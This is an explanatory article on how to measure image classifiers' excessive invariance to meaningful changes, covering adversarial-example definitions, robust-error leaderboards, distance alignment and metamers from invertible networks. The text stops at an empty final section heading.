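# How to measure and compare image classifiers' failure to respond to changes in meaning

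## What does it mean for a classifier to ignore too much of an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. For a photograph the label might be "goldfinch" or "hermit crab"; for a scanned digit it is a number from 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers (weights) set by training on labelled examples. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of new images that the classifier labels correctly.

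A classifier with high accuracy can still fail systematically on altered images. One such failure is excessive sensitivity, where the classifier's answer changes although nothing relevant in the image has changed. Another is excessive invariance, or under-sensitivity, where its answer stays the same although the image now shows something else.

### From pixels to a decision

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, is 28 by 28 pixels, so its list has 784 numbers, each representing a shade of grey between 0 and 1. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which uses its weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into a new list. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, so there are ten logits for digits.

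The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with three classes, cat, chicken and dog. Their logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, which here is chicken.

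Each of these last steps discards information. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the logits cannot be recovered from the probabilities. The decision keeps even less information, since the classifier answers "chicken" whether the probability of chicken is 0.69 or 0.99.

A classifier has to ignore many of the differences between images. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible 28-by-28 images, and a digit classifier gives each of them one of only ten labels. People read a 3 as a 3 whether the pen was thick or thin, and a good classifier should too. It ignores too much only when it ignores a difference that people use to decide what the image shows.

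Deciding whether a classifier ignores too much of an image requires a source of correct labels. Researchers call this source the oracle and write it as a function O that gives every image its true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a "garbage class" for images that nobody could sensibly label. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label for an altered digit only if at least 70% of the people they asked agreed on it. A stricter threshold would leave fewer images with a changed label.

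### Two altered 3s

Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3, and people read the result as a 5. Models that are too invariant still classify it as a 3.

We can instead leave the original 3's shape alone and add noise too faint to see, chosen to push the network's scores towards another class. People still see the same 3, but the network returns 5.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), by Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge, calls a change to an image semantic if it alters the oracle's label and a nuisance change if it does not. The 20-pixel edit is semantic, and the noise is a nuisance change. The distinction does not depend on the size of the change. Shifting the whole digit two pixels to the left would usually alter far more than 20 pixels, but the digit would still be a 3.

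Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and D for the model's decision. The two failures are then:

- **Sensitivity-based adversarial example** (also "perturbation-based"): D(x′) ≠ D(x), but O(x′) = O(x). The noisy 3 is one.
- **Invariance-based adversarial example:** D(x′) = D(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x). The 3 that became a 5 is one.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) also requires that an algorithm made x′ from x on purpose for x′ to count as "adversarial". This excludes unmodified images that the model gets wrong. Tramèr and colleagues further require that the model labelled x correctly.

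Most work on altered images limits how much the attacker may change an image. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is usually a maximum distance between the original and altered pixels, such as the number of pixels that differ or the largest change to any one pixel. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates sensitivity-based examples within the budget during training and teaches the network to give them the original image's label.

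### What a network cannot tell apart

Excessive invariance has a natural description in terms of pre-images. The pre-image of a value is the set of all inputs that lead to it. For a given image x, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* distinguishes three such sets, according to where in the network one looks:

- the layer pre-image: all images that produce the same numbers as x at some chosen layer;
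- the logit pre-image: all images that produce the same logits as x;
- the decision pre-image: all images that receive the same label as x.

Each set contains the one listed before it. If two images produce the same numbers at a layer, the logits computed from those numbers are also the same, and equal logits give equal decisions. The reverse does not hold, since two images can both be classified as "3" with quite different logits. At each level, an invariance-based adversarial example is an image in the pre-image of x that the oracle labels differently from x.

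Two related concepts loosen or change the condition. A level set contains all inputs for which a model gives the same confidence for a class. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image in a chosen layer.

A classifier can give the same logits to a large set of images. The simplest digit classifier, for example, computes each of its ten logits as a weighted sum of the image's 784 pixels. Ten sums can depend on at most ten independent directions of change, so the image can vary in at least 774 independent directions without changing any logit. This count doesn't measure whether people would notice those changes, which is the more important question.

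Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, for a linear model like this, sensitivity and invariance depend on different properties of the weights, so knowing one does not determine the other. Sensitivity, or how strongly the output can react to a change in the input, depends on the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input. Invariance, or which changes the output misses, depends on the smallest singular value and on the null space, the set of directions that the matrix sends to zero.

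They also give an example of a design choice that has both good and bad effects. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above it white. Small changes will rarely fool it, since most pixels in MNIST are already close to black or white and will stay on the same side of the threshold. But this step also erases extra strokes drawn in a grey just under 0.5. A person can read a 1 with such strokes as a 4, while the network receives the same black-and-white image as it does for the original 1.

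The extreme case is a classifier that returns "3" for every image. No perturbation changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense on images of 3s. Its decision pre-image is the entire space of images. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that evaluating a model requires tracking accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

### The same image can count as either failure

Both definitions compare an altered image with a reference image, and the verdict depends on which reference one picks. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* sets this out in a pair of equations. Take the edited digit x′, which people read as a 5 and the model calls a 3. Against the original 3, the oracle's label has changed and the model's has not:

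D(x′) = D(x) = 3, O(x′) = 5 ≠ O(x) = 3.

Now compare it with some ordinary 5, call it y, that the model labels correctly. This time the oracle's label is the same for both images and the model's differs:

O(x′) = O(y) = 5, D(x′) = 3 ≠ D(y) = 5.

Nothing about x′ is different in the second comparison. The noisy 3 can switch sides in the same way.

| Altered image | Reference image | Oracle's label | Model's label | Failure |
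|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited digit | Original 3 | 3 → 5 | stays 3 | Excessive invariance |
| Edited digit | An ordinary 5 | stays 5 | 5 → 3 | Excessive sensitivity |
| Noisy digit | Original 3 | stays 3 | 3 → 5 | Excessive sensitivity |
| Noisy digit | An ordinary 5 | 5 → 3 | stays 5 | Excessive invariance |

A toy problem from Jacobsen and colleagues shows why both attacks are needed, even if every misread image could fit under either heading. Each point lies in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The task is to say which sphere a point is on, so the true label depends only on the distance from the centre. Their classifier works out that distance from 490 coordinates and ignores the other ten. It is right on almost all ordinary test points.

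Increasing only the ten missing coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until its full distance reaches 1.3 moves it to the outer sphere. The classifier still returns "inner" because the 490 coordinates it uses have not changed, which is an invariance failure. A sensitivity failure occurs when a point slides along the outer sphere, shifting length out of the 490 coordinates and into the ten, and at some stage the output flips to "inner" although the true label is still "outer".

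Both attacks end at outer points with too much of their length in the coordinates that the classifier ignores, but each works from only one of the spheres. Sliding a point around the inner sphere never changes the output, and an outer point cannot move to the inner sphere without changing it. So a tester who ran only one kind of attack, on a sample drawn mostly from the sphere where that attack fails, would find almost nothing wrong.

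With real images, the reference x is normally the picture the attacker started from, and the definition of an invariance-based example must limit how x′ relates to it. Tramèr and colleagues note that the definition is trivial without such a limit. Given an 8, any unmodified digit of another class that the model misreads as an 8 would qualify, so the measure would just count ordinary errors again. They therefore require x′ to lie within ε of x. The 2018 paper allows changes of any size but can require x and x′ to match deeper inside the network, for instance on all ten logits, which an ordinary misread digit will almost never do. A model could do well under one of these requirements and badly under the other.

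Tramèr and colleagues also rule out the garbage class by requiring the altered image to have a new label, not just to lose the old one. Their definition therefore excludes a related failure, in which a model keeps the old label for an image that has lost it without gaining a new one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by moving the image at least a set distance from the original while adjusting it so that the model keeps its label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacked models kept the original image's correct label every time, with close to 100% confidence. A second network that had no part in making the images recognised only 48.5% of them at the largest distance. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. A pilot with five participants also found a gap between people and the attacked models, though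 this evidence is more limited. When an image has become colour noise, however, the right answer is presumably no label, which a classifier limited to ten classes cannot give.

### Two meanings of "nuisance"

So far "nuisance" has meant whatever makes no difference to the oracle's label. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2018) defines a nuisance statistically, as a random variable n that affects the data but carries no information about the label y. In symbols, I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable carries about another. Lighting and position are typical examples.

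The statistical definition can differ from people's judgement because it depends on the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues mention that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, although it presumably has very little to do with being an 8. The count is therefore not a nuisance in MNIST by Achille and Soatto's definition, even though a person reading the digit would consider it one as long as the shape stays the same.

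*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* also gives the word "nuisance" another sense. Its experiments use a network that can run backwards, from output to image. The network's final output consists of the logits, which determine the decision, and the remaining variables, which the paper calls "nuisance" variables because the decision does not depend on them. Yet these variables largely determine what a person sees in the image.

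"Changing the nuisance features" can therefore describe two opposite tests. In one, the experimenter changes the lighting or the slant of the handwriting, and the model's output should stay the same. In the other, the experimenter holds the logits fixed and replaces the remaining variables with those of a different image. The output then stays the same by construction, and the model has failed if people now see a different digit. "Discarded variables" is a safer name for these remaining variables, since it describes what the network does with them without implying that people don't need them.

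The model-centred use is still current. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) render 3D objects under nine controllable conditions, including camera distance, light and background colour, to test which of these a model treats as signal and which as nuisance. For a person, nearly all such variation is nuisance, at least until the camera is so far away that the object fills only a few pixels. If a model's answer depends on camera height, the model is treating that height as signal.

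### Why anyone wants a score

One reason to measure this failure is to choose between models. Galella and colleagues tested 20 classifiers and found that overall accuracy did not reveal differences in what drove their predictions. They tested nuisance changes, so their results directly concern excessive sensitivity. But accuracy can also hide the opposite failure, since the classifier on the spheres was almost perfect on ordinary points even though it ignored ten coordinates entirely.

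The other reason is to check whether a training method helps. Adversarial training reduces the errors that small perturbations cause, and developers can measure that improvement with existing tests. But Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained to withstand larger perturbations agreed less often with people's new labels for altered digits. A developer who tracked only the standard robustness figure would have judged each of those models better than the last.

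## Why is there no standard score, as there is for small perturbations?

Researchers have a standard score for excessive sensitivity, which is a model's accuracy under attack. They can measure it for a new model with a public program and compare the result with other models' on a leaderboard. Excessive invariance has no such score, mainly because testing for it requires asking people what an altered image shows, which testing for sensitivity does not.

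### How robust error ranks models

The standard score is robust error, the share of test images on which an attacker with a given budget can make the model wrong. Tramèr and colleagues write it as

L_ε(f) = E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ].

Here f(x) is the label that model f gives to image x, y is the image's correct label in the dataset, and Δ is the change to its pixels. The term 1{…} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 if at least one change within the budget makes the model wrong, and E averages the result over the test images. If such a change exists for 300 of 1,000 images, robust error is 30% and its complement, robust accuracy, is 70%.

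The figure can be used to rank models only if everyone computes it the same way, which first requires a shared limit on how much an image may change. On CIFAR-10, testers usually let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They write this as ℓ∞ = 8/255, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Another common choice is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images.

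Testers also need a shared attack, because nobody can try every change within the budget. Most attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which works out which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, takes a step in that direction, pulls any pixel that has moved too far back inside the budget, and repeats. AutoAttack, the most widely used program, runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the nearest point where the decision changes, and Square Attack, which works without gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

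The formula also compares the model's answer on the altered image with y, the label of the original. Testers already have y from the dataset, but they have to assume that no change within the budget alters what people see.

This assumption hides a choice between three definitions of an adversarial example, which *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares. With x′ again the altered image and O the oracle, they are:

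- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ O(x);
- error region: f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

If people give both images the same label and the model was right about the original, the three definitions agree. They give different results for the 3 edited into a 5, which the model still labels 3. The model passes under the first two definitions because its prediction hasn't changed and matches the original label. It fails only under the third, which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes as typically not measurable, since altered images usually come without labels.

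### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its common test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tracks: 98 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget, 20 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. A September 2026 paper, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

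The score varies widely between models. As of April 2026, the top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. A network trained without any defence labelled 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.0% under attack.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed on images where the tested one failed. A stronger attack can therefore change the ranking of models. RobustBench lists a model called MeanSparse with 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its unusual design lowered the figure to 73.10%, so it ranks second. Bunzel used the AutoAttack figures and names it as the most robust model. The top two models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 also swap places, scoring 44.78% and 42.67% under AutoAttack but 42.25% and 42.66% under the best known attack.

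Such corrections are easy to make because anyone with a stronger attack can run it on a public model, and the result is valid without new human labels. Researchers can also rank the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which scores an attack by how close it comes to the smallest change that fools a model. The equivalent for invariance would be the smallest change that alters the oracle's label, which no program can look up.

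### When small changes do alter the label

The assumption about labels is not quite true even at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model at the top of the CIFAR-10 list and also examined the images that fooled it. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid.

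Some of these images no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of them, or roughly 280, most of the people gave the same "wrong" label as the model. The attack had apparently changed the image's class, and the model had changed its label to match. The leaderboard counts each of these as an error. A model that kept the old label would gain a point for it, even though keeping that label is an invariance failure.

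When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, their model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact number of invalid images is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from their own team. At this perturbation size, a leaderboard is still useful despite the invalid images, since ordinary networks score near zero and the best score around 74%. A test of invariance can't treat label changes as a small source of error, because every image in it has a changed label.

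### What an invariance score has to specify

One can write a general form for a score of excessive invariance:

S(f) = (1/Z) · A { m(F(x), F(x′)) }, for x in X and x′ in T(x) with a new oracle label.

X is the set of starting images, and T(x) is the set of altered images allowed for x. The oracle determines which altered images have a new label. F is the output the tester looks at, such as the label or the logits, and m measures how far it moved. A combines the results for all pairs into one number, for instance by averaging them or taking the worst. Z is a normaliser that puts different models on one scale. A low S means that the output moved little when the meaning changed.

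Robust error has a similar form, but almost every part of it is standard. X is the test set, and T(x) is every image within 8/255 of x. The tester takes the worst case for each image, averages over images, and needs neither an oracle nor a normaliser. For invariance, no part is standard, and a different choice for any of them can make two scores incomparable.

The crudest output measure would be whether a model has a non-trivial pre-image, meaning one that holds more than the original image. Nearly every network has one, so this test can't rank them. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* mentions two common causes: subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of its numbers, and ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, so that two inputs differing only in how negative those numbers are become identical. The weighted-sum classifier has such pre-images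 without either, and so does any other continuous function from 784 pixels to ten logits. Even a perfect classifier has huge decision pre-images, since it gives all 3s one label.

The choice between comparing logits and comparing labels can reverse the conclusion. Engstrom and co-authors found in 2019 that it is hard to find two images with different human labels and nearly equal logits in adversarially trained models, although such pairs are common in ordinary models. Adversarial training therefore reduces excessive invariance as measured by logits, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it makes the problem worse as measured by the final label within a limit on pixel changes. Both results can hold because two images can get the same label without having equal logits.

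A tester who uses labels also has to decide how to score a model that answers "8" to a 3 that has become a 5. The model's output changed, so it was not invariant, but its answer is still wrong.

The allowed changes matter just as much. Without the limit that Tramèr and colleagues place on x′, ordinary misread digits count as successful attacks. If the starting image is an 8, the average form of the score is then the share of other digits that the model calls 8. The worst-case form depends only on whether the model makes this mistake at least once, and almost any model will if the test set is large enough. Jacobsen and colleagues accept the general point, writing that unrestricted adversarial examples are "hard to formalize beyond testing error".

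The normaliser has to handle models that barely react to anything. If testers avoid the oracle by measuring only how far the output moves under nuisance changes, and prefer the model whose output moves least, a classifier that returns "3" for every image scores best. Measuring movement under semantic changes would expose it, but raw movement has no common scale across models. Multiplying all the weights and offsets in a network's last layer by ten makes its logits move ten times as far without changing any decision. Dividing semantic movement by nuisance movement cancels the factor of ten, but for the constant classifier the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

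Normalising against other models can also distort a combined score, as a benchmark in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows. It combines robustness with other qualities after expressing each as a number of standard deviations from the average model. When the researchers switched their robustness test to AutoAttack, nearly all the models' robust accuracy collapsed, with the average falling from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. A few adversarially trained models still reached 0.6 to 0.7, roughly 20 standard deviations above the average, and only adversarially robust models remained in the overall top five. The rank correlation between the two robustness tests was 0.64, so changing the attack also changed how the models ranked on robustness alone.

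### Two models on a number line

A made-up problem shows how the starting point, the budget and the way of averaging interact. Each input is a single number s, and the true label is the sign of s. Model C returns "positive" when s is above −0.5, so it is wrong only between −0.5 and 0. Model D returns "positive" when s is above 0 or below −1.2, so it is wrong only below −1.2.

Both models correctly label the starting point, s = 1. With a budget of 1.4, the tester can go down to −0.4. The correct label changes at 0, so the points with a new label are those between −0.4 and 0. C still returns "positive" for all of them and fails on 100%, while D returns "negative" for all of them and fails on none.

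With a budget of 3, the tester can go down to −2, so the points with a new label now cover a stretch of length 2. C fails between −0.5 and 0, which is 0.5 out of 2, or 25%. D fails between −2 and −1.2, which is 0.8 out of 2, or 40%. The ranking has reversed, although neither model has changed. Their failure rates are equal at a budget of 2.7.

| Start | Budget | Points with a new label | C fails on | D fails on |
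|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | −1.7 to 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 3 | −2 to 0 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | −1 to 0 | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, the budget is still 3 and only the starting point changes. D is again the better model. When the starting point is negative, neither model fails, because both label every positive number correctly.

A worst-case score records only whether the tester can find any failure at all. At a budget of 1.4, C fails and D passes, but at a budget of 3 both fail and the score no longer separates them. Something similar has happened with real models. *MultiRobustBench*, as *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises it, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and worst-case robustness across the attacks was below random guessing.

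Measuring the distance to the nearest failure avoids the tie. From s = 1, C's failures begin just beyond a distance of 1 and D's just beyond 2.2, so D ranks higher whatever the budget. But this ranking doesn't reflect that D is wrong about every number below −1.2.

The percentages in the table also depend on counting every point on the line equally. Images have no such natural weighting. If every possible setting of the pixels counted equally, nearly all the images would be noise, so any average has to depend on how the altered images are produced.

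### Agreement can fix the budget

Rankings by robust error can also change with the perturbation budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four defences on CIFAR-10 at three common budgets. The adversarially trained model had the lowest robust error at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). A model trained with another defence went from 43% to 73%, which was the lowest of the four at 8/255. They also proved that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is better at every budget in one set and the second is better at every budget in the other.

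Risse and colleagues propose comparing whole curves of robust error plotted against the budget, an idea that *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced. Of 22 papers on robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, they found that 12 gave results for only one budget. They also knew of no published reason for the usual budgets.

Classifiers have a standard ranking for robustness to small perturbations because enough researchers agreed on a budget of 8/255, even though that number is arbitrary. Researchers could also agree on the budget, averaging and normaliser for an invariance score, but they can't settle by agreement what an altered image shows.

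### Why a better distance doesn't remove the need for people

One solution would be a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. A limit on that distance could then separate nuisance changes from semantic ones without anyone looking at the images.

Pixel distance doesn't show whether a change alters an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch clearly recognisable. A model that keeps its answer fixed for every change of that size will therefore miss the pineapple, but if it reacts to all of them, it will also react to noise.

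They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if it satisfies the following condition. Take any image x, any image x₁ with the same label and any image x₂ with a different label. Then

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

If the condition fails at some image x, the distance is misaligned and no budget is right for x. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new label. Misalignment at x means that some image with the same label as x is farther away than ε*(x). A model that is robust only up to ε*(x) may still misclassify that image, which is a sensitivity failure. If the model is robust beyond ε*(x), it also gives the same answer for the nearest image with a new label, which is an invariance failure.

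Lemma 4 of the same paper shows that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, because each can be built from the other.

Suppose first that someone has an aligned distance. They can then build a nearest-neighbour classifier from one labelled example of each class, which for digits means ten images. The classifier gives a new image the label of the closest example. Only one example has the same true label as the new image, and by the definition of alignment it is closer than the other nine, so the classifier is always right.

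Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. They can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives both the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Images with the same label are then always closer than images with different labels, so the distance is aligned.

So anyone who could build the ideal distance for testing classifiers would no longer need the classifiers. But the lemma concerns perfect alignment, which is a much stronger condition than a ranking needs. It requires every 3, however odd, to be closer to every other 3 than to any digit that is not a 3.

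### Would an approximate distance be enough?

To rank models, a tester only has to get their order right, so errors in the distance don't matter if they affect all models equally. Here, the errors probably affect some models more than others.

Suppose a distance-based rule selects pairs of images as semantic changes and is wrong about a share q of them, where people would have kept the old label. Let r be the rate at which a model wrongly keeps its label on the genuine changes, and k the rate at which it rightly keeps its label on the mistaken ones. The tester then measures a failure rate of

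M = (1 − q) · r + q · k.

If two models have the same k, ranking them by M, the measured failure rate, also ranks them by r. But adversarial training is meant to raise k, and a difference in k can reverse the ranking. Suppose q = 0.2. A robust model with r = 30% and k = 95% has a measured failure rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95% = 43%. An ordinary model with r = 35% and k = 60% has a rate of 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 60% = 40%. The robust model does better on both kinds of pair but has the higher measured failure rate. The ranking by M is certain to match the ranking by r, whatever the values of k, only when the measured rates differ by more than q, which is 20 percentage points here.

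Researchers have built distances that are better than pixel norms. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure a change δ to an image x by how far it moves towards another class:

d(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

A direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u, and g(x, u) is the distance along u at which the label changes. A value of 1 means that δ covers that full distance in some unsafe direction. Noise and blur score low even when they change the pixels a lot, because they barely move the image towards any other class.

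The exact version of this measure starts from the true label of every possible image, as Lemma 4 would suggest. The practical version estimates the unsafe directions by drawing lines from x to training images of other classes. On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues found it competitive with DreamSim, a neural network that other researchers had tuned on human judgements of similarity, at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. They designed the measure to keep label-changing images out of tests for sensitivity. Someone testing for invariance could instead use it to look for images whose label has probably changed, though each result would still be only a guess.

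Distances that rely on a neural network carry an additional risk, because the network may share weaknesses with the models under test. Muthukumar and colleagues note that all such distances are open to attack. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) gives an example involving CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description. The researchers generated images to fool a chosen classifier and used CLIP to check whether the images still showed the intended object. The CLIP scores depended on which classifier the attack had targeted (p < 0.02), so images aimed at one network had also affected CLIP.

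For invariance, errors that the judging network shares with the model could be worse than random errors. If both are insensitive to the same stroke, the judging network will still classify the edited digit as a 3. The pair is then left out of the test, and the model's failure isn't counted. Failures of models with different insensitivities are still counted, so the test favors models that share the judging network's errors.

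Tramèr and colleagues use pixel distance only to propose altered images, which people then label. Because human labels are expensive, they show the same altered images to every model. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it gives up the main strength of AutoAttack, which searches for each model's weaknesses separately. A model whose blind spots lie outside the shared set will look better than it is. An attack adapted to each model would find more of these blind spots, but people would have to label a new set of images for every model.

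## What can be measured in a network that can be run backwards?

With most networks, a tester has to search for an image that the model confuses with another. In a few networks, every step from pixels to logits can be reversed exactly, so the tester can choose the logits and calculate an image that produces them, without needing a perturbation budget or a distance measure. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* uses such a network to make test images, to estimate how much information about the label the decision leaves unused, and to train a network that leaves less unused. Any of these could be the basis of a score.

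### How the network keeps everything

The network is a fully invertible RevNet. Its building block, the additive coupling step, splits a list of numbers into two parts, a and b. It leaves a as it is and adds some function t of a to b:

a′ = a, b′ = b + t(a).

Calculating t again from the unchanged part and subtracting it from the changed part undoes the step. If a = 2, b = 5 and t(2) = 3, the step gives (2, 8), and subtracting 3 from 8 recovers the 5. This never requires reversing t, so t can be an ordinary small network that discards information. The two parts swap roles from step to step, so every number eventually changes.

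A network built this way has as many outputs as inputs. It turns a 28-by-28 image of a digit, which is 784 numbers, into 784 variables. Ten of them, written z_s, are the logits, and the other 774, written z_n, are the discarded variables. Colour photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are commonly input at 224 by 224 pixels. The network then has 150,528 variables, and 149,528 of them are not used in the decision.

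Earlier invertible RevNets ended in a layer that computed each logit as a weighted sum of all the variables. The fully invertible version drops that layer and uses some of the variables directly as logits, so a tester can change the discarded variables without changing the logits. The designer chooses the logit variables before training, and taking the first ones in the list works.

This design cost some accuracy. On ImageNet, the network's first choice was wrong for 29.5% of images, against 24.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

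### Giving one image the logits of another

Metameric sampling uses two images, A and B. The tester runs both forward, keeps the logits of A and the discarded variables of B, and runs the combination backwards:

x_met = F⁻¹( z_s(A), z_n(B) ).

Here F is the whole map from pixels to variables, and F⁻¹ is its inverse. The new image, x_met, has exactly the same logits as A, so the network gives it the same label with the same confidence. If the logits captured everything that makes A a 3, x_met would also be a 3, perhaps with the slant and pen width of B.

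On both MNIST and ImageNet, the combined image mostly looked like B. On ImageNet, all 1,000 logits stayed fixed while the visible content became that of another photograph. When the researchers gradually moved a digit's discarded variables towards those of a target digit, the picture changed into the target while the logits stayed the same.

They also tested the method on a version of the two-spheres problem, with radii of 1 and 10. The network reached almost 100% accuracy. They then took a flat slice of the space through a point and one of its metamers and coloured it by the network's answer. Within that slice, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer. The oracle for this task is a formula, so nobody has to judge a picture, and a tester could calculate the share of metamers with a changed label for any invertible network.

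For photographs, measuring that share would need human labels. The paper's evidence is a set of pictures, which show convincingly that the failure exists but can't be used to rank two networks that both produce convincing pictures, because nobody counted how often people saw a new class.

The combined images may also be unnatural, because they follow the distribution of real images only if the logits and the discarded variables are statistically independent, which they usually are not in a trained network. Taking the discarded variables from a real image still makes the results look much more natural. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) calculates inputs from prescribed class scores by other means and obtains near-perfect scores for images that resemble random noise. Such images show that the model accepts nonsense, but they can't show that it fails to respond to a change in meaning, because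 they have no new correct label.

### Does the method need an invertible network?

*Adversarial Examples* (2019), a page of reading notes on the paper, objects that fully reversible networks are rare in practice and that the analysis may reveal little about standard ones. The paper partly answers this with an attack on a ResNet-152, which isn't invertible. The attack adjusted the pixels of one image until its logits nearly matched those of another, and the image kept its own content, as in the invertible case. So the failure isn't limited to invertible networks. But the match is only approximate and depends on how well the search works, so a model that seems to resist the attack may just be hard to search.

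For one very simple classifier, the exact calculation needs no special design. If the logits are weighted sums of the pixels, with weights in a matrix W, then

x_met = B + W⁺ ( W·A − W·B ).

The bracketed term is the change in logits that would turn B's logits into A's. The pseudo-inverse W⁺ converts it into the smallest pixel change that has this effect. With ten independent logits, x_met has the same logits as A and differs from B along at most ten of 784 directions.

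*Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to non-linear networks with a built-in pseudo-inverse. The paper's update moves any image to the closest one with a prescribed output, and the paper applies it to classification among other tasks. A tester could use it to make metamers without handling the discarded variables. But the network again needs the right architecture from the start, so the method would not apply to a model that someone else has already trained.

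Some ordinary networks do allow an exact replacement. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) describes a method by Li and Short for networks with ReLU layers. It finds the directions that the first layer's weights send to zero and replaces the part of an image that lies along them. People can't recognise the result, but the network classifies it exactly as before. The number of these directions is a poor score because it reflects the size of the first layer more than anything the network has learned. A first layer that takes 784 pixels and returns 100 numbers sends at least 684 directions to zero, even with random weights. A layer that returns more numbers than it takes in may send none to zero, although later layers can still discard most of the image.

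A mathematically invertible network can still fail when a computer runs it backwards. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, ran images forward and back through Glow, an invertible image generator trained on CIFAR-10. Glow reconstructed every CIFAR-10 image, but 38.9% of images from another photo collection, tinyImageNet, and 100% of noise images gave an infinite error. Glow's coupling steps multiply as well as add, so the reverse pass has to divide. Dividing by a small factor such as 0.1 at many steps magnifies rounding errors. A second generator, Residual Flow, had no infinite errors on any of the collections.

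Additive steps like those in a RevNet are more stable, and Behrmann and colleagues prove a fixed bound on how much they can magnify errors. But metamers are unusual inputs by design, so it makes sense to run each one forward again and compare its logits with those of A.

### How much do the discarded variables reveal about the label?

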